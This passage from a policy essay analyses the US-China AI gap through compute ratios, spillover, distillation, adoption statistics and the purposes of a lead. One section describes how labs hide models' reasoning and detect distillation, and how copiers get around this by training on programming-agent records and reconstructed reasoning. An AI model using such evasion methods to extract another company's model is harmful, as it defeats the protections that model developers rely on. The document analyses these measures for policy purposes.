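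Only a few Chinese models released since July 2026, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are likely to have set a record. Those are enough to show whether the lag has jumped by six months, but not whether it has changed by two or three. The November reports that China was falling further behind were therefore premature as claims about general ability. Artificial Analysis could quickly resolve part of the question by publishing scores for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 under its new method. If those two models are also about 18 points apart, the gap on that index has not widened since August.

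## How followers catch up without matching hardware

America's top AI labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, but the best Chinese models trail by only seven months on average. By the earlier conversion, the hardware gap alone would put them about 13 months behind. Spillover from the leading labs probably accounts for most of the difference.

### Old capabilities get cheaper

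Training a program to classify pictures in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons for such falls. Chips were doubling the operations they performed per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the operations this task required every nine months. Together these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold.

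Falling costs have two effects. Under the access effect, more developers can afford a given capability. Under the performance effect, each developer gets a better model for the same money. Suppose that a capability needs 100 units of compute with the methods of year 0, that the leader has 32 units and the follower 2, and that better methods quadruple the value of every unit each year:

| Year | Value of the leader's 32 units | Value of the follower's 2 units |
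|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 128 | 8 |
| 2 | 512 | 32 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 128 |

The leader gains the capability in year 1, the follower in year 3, and a small research group with an eighth of a unit of compute in year 5. But by year 3 the leader can train a model that needs 16 times as much compute as the follower's. Better methods eventually spread every capability, but the compute ratio remains 16 and the lag remains two years.

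Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. In practice, leaders also spend more each year and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the richest lab can no longer be much better at that task than a student.

For language models, the training compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling much faster than fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 60-fold a year by one way of averaging and 16-fold by another. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version considered this an overestimate but thought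 that threefold was too low.

How soon a follower catches up depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a follower starts with a sixteenth of the compute that a new capability took, and nearly doubles its own compute each year, as IFP expected of China. It would reach that capability in 19 months if the compute needed fell threefold a year, 10 months if it fell 16-fold and 7 months if it fell 60-fold.

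The average Chinese lag is also seven months, but that doesn't prove that cheaper training explains the whole lag. Some of the models behind these estimates learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the measured fall in cost probably already reflects some distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that changing the usual assumptions can move some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Some of the most valuable methods save more compute at larger scales, so they help the leader more than the follower.

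### Ideas, people and open models

In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods at the frontier now spread mainly when employees change companies. These moves can help either China or the United States, and may well favour the United States. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

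A follower also benefits from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first one did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs followed within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. The effect can extend to a company's choice of business. *The Imitation Trap*, published in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

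A follower that knows what works still has to implement it. A training run takes perhaps three months, and the leader advances in that time. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu also use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what the leaders have learned.

Open-weight models save a follower more than ideas do, because a lab can download one and improve it without paying for the first and longest stage of training. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 this way, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, credits open releases with faster iteration among Chinese labs. But American labs can study the same models, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed models. Sharing them therefore helps weaker Chinese labs catch up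 with stronger ones more than it helps the strongest catch up with American labs.

Waiting also makes training material cheaper. Labs buy specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. According to ChinaTalk, the leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps followers.

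Theft is the fastest way for a follower to obtain a leading model, though the follower would still need chips to run it. Pilz and colleagues warn that a state or competitor could steal such a model's parameters, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists industrial espionage among the ways China has sought to overcome the chip controls.

### What distillation saves

In distillation, a developer asks one model, the teacher, many questions and trains another, the student, on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American labs, calls distillation "adversarial" when someone copies another company's model through covert or indirect access, often in breach of that company's terms of use.

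Distillation saves compute because the teacher model has already done the search for solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now use over half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A student model can learn from the successful attempts alone. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

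Larger student models learn more from a teacher's answers. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Students trained on its answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A lab without the chips to train and run a large student therefore gains less from the same answers, so chip controls also weaken distillation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the reasons to tighten the controls.

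Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On a set of graduate-level science questions, distillation from R1 improved models as much as several times more initial training would have. On some mathematics, the equivalent was hundreds of times more, or higher. The savings were smaller across a broader range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Developing reasoning across many kinds of tasks still takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

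### The estimate of 6.5 months

IFP's estimate of how much distillation helps China is the most widely quoted. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started with the 13-month lead that compute alone implies and used scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's R1 experiments, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That matches the conversion rate of 3.25 months per doubling, since four times as many chips is two doublings.

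The R1 experiments could support very different estimates of how much compute distillation saves. A twofold saving is worth about three months and an eightfold saving about ten, and both are roughly compatible with Epoch's "several times". A hundredfold saving, as in some of the mathematics results, would be worth nearly 22 months and would put China ahead of the United States. The share of compute that American firms spend on reinforcement learning offers a rough check. If that share were half, a follower that skipped all of the reinforcement learning and nothing else would make a twofold saving. A fourfold saving would require the share to be three-quarters, or distillation to replace other work too, such as failed experiments.

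Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the measured gap, which would mean that staff moving between labs, published papers and cheaper data contributed almost nothing. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months. It also adds about two months to the American lead because labs finish some models long before releasing them. Together, these adjustments would put China more than 15 months behind without spillover, further than the compute ratio predicts, although ChinaTalk's own summary gives 13 to 14 months.

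IFP's August report instead used a compute ratio of about 10, a lead of about eight months, and roughly seven more months if the United States could counter distillation. The lead and the additional months also add up to 15, whereas a compute ratio of 10 converts to only 11 months. The report attributes the seven months to "a US industry estimate", so the figure may come from companies with a stake in the answer. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap "could almost double" from its present three to six months. All these figures imply that distillation shortens the lead by months rather than weeks or years, but they come from a small group of people using much the same evidence.

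Chinese labs would also adapt if they could no longer distil. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes distillation as a quick way to make up for missing data. American labs fill the same need by paying mathematicians, scientists and doctors to solve problems and write down their reasoning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls this distilling from humans, and points out that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. A lasting ban on distillation might therefore set China back 6.5 months at first, and less once its labs had paid for their own data.

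### How much China invents

Some of China's progress does not come from copying. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese labs publish. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. Judging by papers at the main AI conference, more than half of the world's best AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the United States.

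Epoch AI accepts that Chinese labs innovate but doubts that this explains the small gap. An invention narrows the gap only if it helps the inventor more than the leader, and American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. Testing new methods takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. Google and OpenAI also produced most of the largest advances, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and reasoning models. Invention could still let a lab with little compute overtake the leaders, which copying can hardly do.

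*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that the steady lag since early 2025 is evidence of copying, because a repeated cycle of distillation and release would produce a steady lag and independent work would not. However, as shown earlier, two countries that learned nothing from each other would also keep a constant lag if they followed the same growth path. The lag also hasn't been very steady, since it grew from four months to nine in the second half of 2025.

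ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an exception among Chinese developers. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One explanation in the press was fear of the White House. Another, from the Chinese outlet LatePost, was that Zhang thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude.

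Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation, and that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Large American companies also defend distillation as ordinary practice. Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed* reports that in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies described it as "a widely used technique for model improvement" in an open letter opposing early restrictions on open-weight models, which some of the signatories sell or run. Whether a developer had permission to distill another company's model is a question for courts and legislators, and does not affect how much the student model learns.

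### The disclosures of 2026

Most public evidence about the scale of copying comes from Anthropic. In February the company said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). In June, Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba. By September the count had passed 180 million exchanges in five months from five Chinese firms, 151 million of them from Alibaba.

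OpenAI has made similar disclosures to Congress, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In an April memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors, including China, of running distillation campaigns. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but he did not publish it.

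The rising numbers may mean more copying, better detection or both. They are also a poor measure of how much the student models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign, since labs often use another model just to clean up data they already have. It describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February as very mixed.

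Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see this. Chinese developers sell competing models at much lower prices, and Anthropic has been preparing to go public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well it could defend its lead. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would hurt its Chinese competitors. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics have accused Anthropic of hypocrisy for objecting to copying after training on other people's work. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's counts may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

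### Why the defences leave gaps

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect requests that resemble distillation. They have also moved to fix a weakness discovered in August that exposed the reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

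Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. The company can count only the collection it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways around the measures. It might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously, or that it expects to lose more to Chinese competitors if it does nothing.

Even a cut that really is 99% might not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from its 13 million exchanges, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, and a 99% cut with 1 billion. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, 1% of them would still contain 12 billion. Matching a current frontier model takes far more data than distilling R1 did, and answers without the reasoning are less useful,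 so these figures show only that the percentage alone can't determine whether a cut is enough.

Hiding a model's reasoning works best when the final answer reveals little, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is one number. It works less well for programming. When Claude works as a programming agent, it reads files, edits them and runs tests, mostly on the customer's own computer, so the customer has to see each action and the resulting code. A follower can train a model on that record, using automated tests to discard code that fails, and then improve the model by reinforcement learning, all without the hidden reasoning. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically.

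Chinese labs appear to have relied on copying most in programming, where they are also closest to the frontier. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on programming agents, and Alibaba's on software engineering and long tasks. If the new defences work as described, Chinese models should fall behind sooner in mathematics and similar reasoning than in programming. In *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), RAND doubts that technical measures alone will change the incentive to distil and suggests that governments may need broader policies.

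### Gaps of the same size with different causes

A gap between models reflects both the difference in hardware and the amount of spillover. With the earlier conversion, and with spillover treated as a saving in the compute a follower needs:

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio / saving from spillover)

Very different situations then produce the same measured gap:

| Compute ratio | Saving from spillover | Gap now | Gap if spillover stopped |
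|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 16 | 4-fold | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 64 | 16-fold | 6.5 months | 19.5 months |

No capability index can distinguish these cases, because all three follower countries would have equally good models. A government that saw a steady gap might conclude that its chip controls had achieved nothing, when the compute ratio had quadrupled and copying had grown enough to offset it. Analysts therefore need to track the compute ratio and spillover separately. The autumn of 2026 could have been a good natural test, but the new rules on rented chips arrived within weeks of the new defences.

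The formula is reliable only near present conditions, because the saving from copying shrinks as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. With equal hardware and a fourfold saving, for example, the formula gives the follower a 6.5-month lead, which copying alone cannot achieve.

A lead in hardware can also disappear in different ways from a lead based on secrecy. A rival needs years to build factories for advanced chips, so a hardware lead is hard to close, but the leader's own government can give part of it away by approving exports. A lead based on secrecy can shrink suddenly through a leak or theft, and it erodes anyway as other labs make the same discoveries. As the catch-up model showed, though, a single theft does not end such a lead.

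Labs must also protect each new model while selling access to it, and any customer can collect its answers. The surest defence is to delay sales. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation gives China about six months, holding American models back six months longer would deprive Chinese labs of about six months of fresh material. The gap between the two countries' best public models might then hardly change, but American customers would also wait six months longer.

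## Use of AI as a second measure of a lead

Delaying the release of American models delays their benefits at home, because a model adds nothing to a country's output or military strength until people use it. A country with slightly worse models could gain more from AI than the country with the best ones if it used them far more widely. Adoption, meaning how widely firms, government and armed forces use AI, therefore needs its own measures.

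### Why wide use may matter more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by using new technology widely, whoever invented it. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine with other inventions. They raise productivity across the whole economy, but only over decades, as ordinary firms learn to use them. Ding argues that this happens fastest in countries that train many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

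Japan is one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and the older theory that power follows the newest industries implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Instead, computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, tests this explanation. David Kang objects that Japan had too few people to catch up, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65%.

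Daniel Drezner's criticism is more damaging to the theory as a guide to policy. He argues that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that officials have little reason to act if the benefits take decades. Ding replies that researchers can identify likely candidates from patents, and that the theory can at least help governments avoid mistakes such as turning away foreign engineering students. The long delay also makes measurement harder, since a country could lead in AI use for years before the lead showed up in its productivity.

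With electricity, the delay came from adapting factories to it, which was harder than buying it. According to *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding co-wrote, factories got most of the benefit only after they had rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own electric motor. AI may spread faster, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in their review whether a technology that replaces workers is a special case.

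### Why armed forces adopt at different speeds

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives a similar account of armies and navies. A military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot, or if adopting it means changing the organisation's main task or demoting its most powerful people. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used carriers mostly to carry spotter planes for those ships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Railways, rifles and the telegraph reached every European country at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

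Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine. He uses the theory to predict that if armed forces can adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and being first will bring little lasting advantage. But if the best military uses need secret research or very large amounts of compute, rich countries will keep their advantage for longer. In either case, the country with the strongest armed forces risks repeating the British mistake.

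There is little public evidence of how far each side has got. Horowitz described Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, when military AI was at an early stage. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. Counts of contracts, patents or announcements would add little, because a navy that bought AI and used it as the British used carriers would score well on all of them. Better evidence would be how often units train with a system and whether commanders have changed their plans because of it.

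### Counting the people who use AI

The United States makes the best models but ranked 21st worldwide for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft data reported in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026). Microsoft estimates that 33.0% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first.

Whether China leads or trails the United States in AI use depends on whose figures are used. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, put the number of generative AI users at over 700 million in June 2026, more than half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That share is at least 17 percentage points above Microsoft's 33.0% for the United States. But when Microsoft measured both countries by the same method, the United States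 led by 26.3% to 15.4%, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), published in February.

Both sources have a weakness that could explain the difference. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company starts from activity on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China, so Microsoft may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) makes clear that CNNIC's total is also an estimate, and CNNIC, as a state body, has some reason to prefer a high one.

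*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (Federal Reserve, 2026) reports an American survey that is more comparable to CNNIC's figure. It found that 50% of adults used generative AI outside work in November 2025, and 41% of workers used it for work. By this comparison, roughly the same share of people use generative AI in both countries, and China has several times as many users. None of these figures distinguishes someone who asks one question a month from a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

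### Counting firms and what they do with AI

American figures for firms vary even more. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) puts the share at 24.6% by early October. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives 46.6%, based on spending by companies in Ramp's own data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports the highest figure, 86%, for small businesses that had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme.

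Wording accounts for some of the spread. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was around 12% in September 2025 and around 30% the following February. If the two series are joined, the increase comes mostly from the change in the question. In October 2026 the bureau, on the orders of the White House, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

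Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026), citing China Daily, reports that more than 30% of large manufacturers in China use AI. The closest American figure is Willison's 40.7%, which covers firms in all industries with at least 250 employees. The ten-point difference means little because the definitions differ so much and a change of wording moved the American figure by more than that.

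Depth of use matters more to Ding's theory, and by that standard adoption has barely begun. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15% of the businesses had fully built AI into their operations. Microsoft also warns against inferring economic benefit from the number of users. In its survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, described in Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), company culture, management support and similar factors were more than twice as strongly linked to AI's perceived effect as the workers' own attitudes. Like the factory owners who had to rearrange their machines, firms seem to need new ways of working before they benefit from AI.

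### Spending, downloads and sales abroad

Spending would indicate value better than a count of users, but the largest published sums are for building AI rather than using it. Chan compares the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years. Those budgets pay for data centres that also train models and serve foreign customers, so they measure domestic use poorly.

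Chinese developers do best on measures of how widely people outside China use their models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and that developers now build more new models on Chinese base models than on American ones. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), CNNIC says the top six models on a mainstream global usage ranking, which it does not name, were all Chinese.

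Rankings of this kind usually count downloads or tokens, neither of which measures economic value. A download counts the same whether a company tries the model once and deletes it or uses that copy to serve millions of people. Most closed American models cannot be downloaded, so they score zero on download counts. Token counts favour models that write at length and models cheap enough for bulk work. Kimi K3 costs about half as much per token as some American rivals, so it would have to process about twice as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Revenue has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who runs a free model on their own machines.

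| Indicator | United States | China | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for running models | No comparable estimate | 431,000 H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | How much each answer is worth |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Behind | Ahead | Closed models; whether anyone uses the download |
| Share of China's AI chip market, 2025 | At most 59% | 41% | Sales in other countries |
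| Cloud services abroad | Sells worldwide | Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent expanding, mainly in emerging markets | Whose models the customers run |

The chip shares are figures from the market researcher IDC, cited in Chan's testimony. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the Chinese market. Hardware denial is supposed to reduce American sales there, so the same number can count as a success for one policy and a failure for another. China's official total for AI compute, 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, cannot replace the first row because it does not separate chips that serve users from chips that train models.

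### Two governments' programmes

China's AI Plus programme treats adoption as the main goal. Chan says it aims to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services, and that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks. The State Council set out the programme in August 2025, calling for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can meet such targets by counting phones whose owners never use the AI assistant. A fairer test would be whether factories that adopt AI produce more with the same workers.

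The American programme promotes the use of American AI abroad. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, with government help such as loans. It is meant to make other countries dependent on American technology, but the November 2026 licence rule makes it harder to sell chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the largest importers.

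The value of a package deal also depends on what the buyer does with it. If a government in Southeast Asia bought Nvidia chips through the programme and ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on them, American chip exports and the market share of Chinese models would both rise.

### How many users a chip can serve

Chip supply limits how much AI is used more directly than it limits the quality of the best model. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, reports that Kimi K3 activates about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Each active parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes roughly 10^11 operations. An H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves a fifth of that in practice, it can produce 2,000 tokens a second, or 173 million a day. If a company serving the model needs enough chips to meet peak demand of three times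 the average, each chip can support 58 million tokens of daily use.

The number of users follows from how they use the model. If someone who chats with it uses 10,000 tokens a day and a programmer with an AI agent uses a million, then:

| Use of a model like Kimi K3 | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 700 million people chatting | About 120,000 |
| 70 million people running agents | About 1.2 million |

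These are rough assumptions, and smaller models would need fewer chips. But they explain how China can be short of chips and still have 700 million users. According to CNNIC, 76% of those users ask AI to answer questions, which takes little compute. Giving one in ten users an agent would take about a quarter of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP attributes to China this year. Chip denial should therefore affect how much work AI does for users more than how many users there are.

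It should also reduce use more than it sets back the best model. By the earlier conversion, halving a developer's compute sets its best model back by about three months. If all the developer's chips were busy, the same cut would halve its capacity to serve users, and recovering that capacity would take about a year if its compute nearly doubled annually.

Efficient models have the opposite effect. Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and would need 56 times as much arithmetic if it used them all. Chan lists other methods that Chinese labs have developed or pushed hard, including ways to spend less computation on long documents and to store parameters in 4 bits each, though some research finds that very low precision makes models worse. A method that halves the computation needed for an answer does as much for adoption as doubling the number of chips. But American labs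 can copy published methods, and cheaper answers encourage people to ask for more.

### What happened to Kimi K3

Three days after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) quotes the company as saying that demand had nearly reached its capacity. Many users also found the model noticeably slower than the best American ones. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, add that the halt applied to consumers and that existing subscribers kept their service while Moonshot added computing power.

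The halt fits the theory that chip supply limits AI use, since Moonshot's model attracted more customers than its hardware could serve. The day before, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had argued that denying Chinese labs high-end chips makes them less able to serve the public abroad.

Three days of excess demand prove little on their own, though. OpenAI had far more chips, but in March 2025 it limited use of a new image generator because its processors could not keep up. Moonshot was also charging about half as much as some American rivals and could have raised its price instead of turning customers away. Chan points to a lack of capital as well as chips, and a start-up with more money might have rented more capacity in advance.

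The trouble that followed Moonshot's next release is stronger evidence, because the company had had three months to prepare. CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* reports that Moonshot apologised in October for limiting subscribers' usage after the launch. Part of the problem was a software fault that used up quotas unnecessarily by calling on too many helper agents. Still, two shortages in a row make it harder to believe that four-fifths of China's chips stand idle, as ChinaTalk assumed in its estimate, unless the idle chips belong to companies that won't or can't rent them to Moonshot.

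Open weights let Moonshot's customers get around part of the limit. The company published Kimi K3's parameters in late July, and anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without Moonshot's chips. *Kimi's Tightrope* (Graham and Xu) gives the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, so holding one copy in memory takes about 20 H100s, which few people have at home. Large cloud companies have the hardware, but the licence requires any reseller with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a deal with Moonshot first.

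Denying China chips limits what Chinese companies can sell directly and how heavily people in China can use AI. It limits the use of Chinese models elsewhere much less, because foreign clouds can run them on American chips. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, may earn a share of the revenue from clouds that run its models.

### Ahead on models and behind on use

Suppose two countries have equal workforces doing the same kinds of work. Country A has the better model, but its people use AI less.

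| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Work the best model could do | 40% | 30% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 50% |
| Work actually done with AI | 8% | 15% |

A leads on models by a third, and B gets nearly twice as much work out of AI. An analyst might combine the two measures by giving the leader on each 100 points and the other country a proportional score. A would get 100 for models and 40 for use, and B would get 75 and 100. With equal weights, B leads by 87.5 to 70. If models count for 80% of the score, A leads by 88 to 80. The countries tie when models count for about 71%, so the choice of weights determines which country is ahead.

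The single score also doesn't show what each country should do. A could catch up by raising its use from 20% to 37.5% of what its model can do or, if its use stayed at 20%, by developing a model that could do 75% of all work. If A denies B chips and B can then run its model for only 10% of its work, B loses a third of the work that AI was doing. B's score on every capability index stays the same, because its model is as good as before.

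## What the lead is for, and how large is enough

How much weight to give AI models relative to AI use, and how many months of lead are enough, depend on what a country wants the lead for. A policy goal is coherent if people can tell when they have reached it, if pursuing it does not defeat it, and if it serves some further end. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" fails the first condition, because officials cannot tell when they have reached it. Whether it meets the other two depends on what the lead is for.

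Making the lead "as large as possible" is a goal with no stopping point, because a lead measured in months does not account for the costs of gaining it. Maximising profit can be a sensible goal because profit is what remains after costs, so a firm stops expanding when another factory would cost more than it earns. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, complains that the US government did no cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. Nobody could show that the goal had been missed, either, because if the lead shrank from twelve months to four, officials could say that four was the most anyone could have achieved.

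In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States should lead on, by how much and for how long, and how China would react. The answers depend on the purpose of the lead.

### Time to repair software

If a country's companies have a model that finds software flaws before other models can, its government can use those flaws in attacks or have them repaired. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the company's Mythos Preview model as an example. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

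For this purpose, the lead has to last as long as the repairs take. If defenders need 12 months and rivals will have the capability in five, some systems will be exposed for seven months. Browsers update themselves, so a few months may be enough for them. The United States had a lead of about that length. In August, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 close to the one CAISI had given Mythos Preview. But equipment in hospitals and power stations can take years to update, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw in machines that don't have it yet.

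Replacing vulnerable encryption may take the longest. In early December 2026, American agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that some of AI's unexpected discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. But replacing encryption everywhere takes years, so even a two-year lead might not be long enough.

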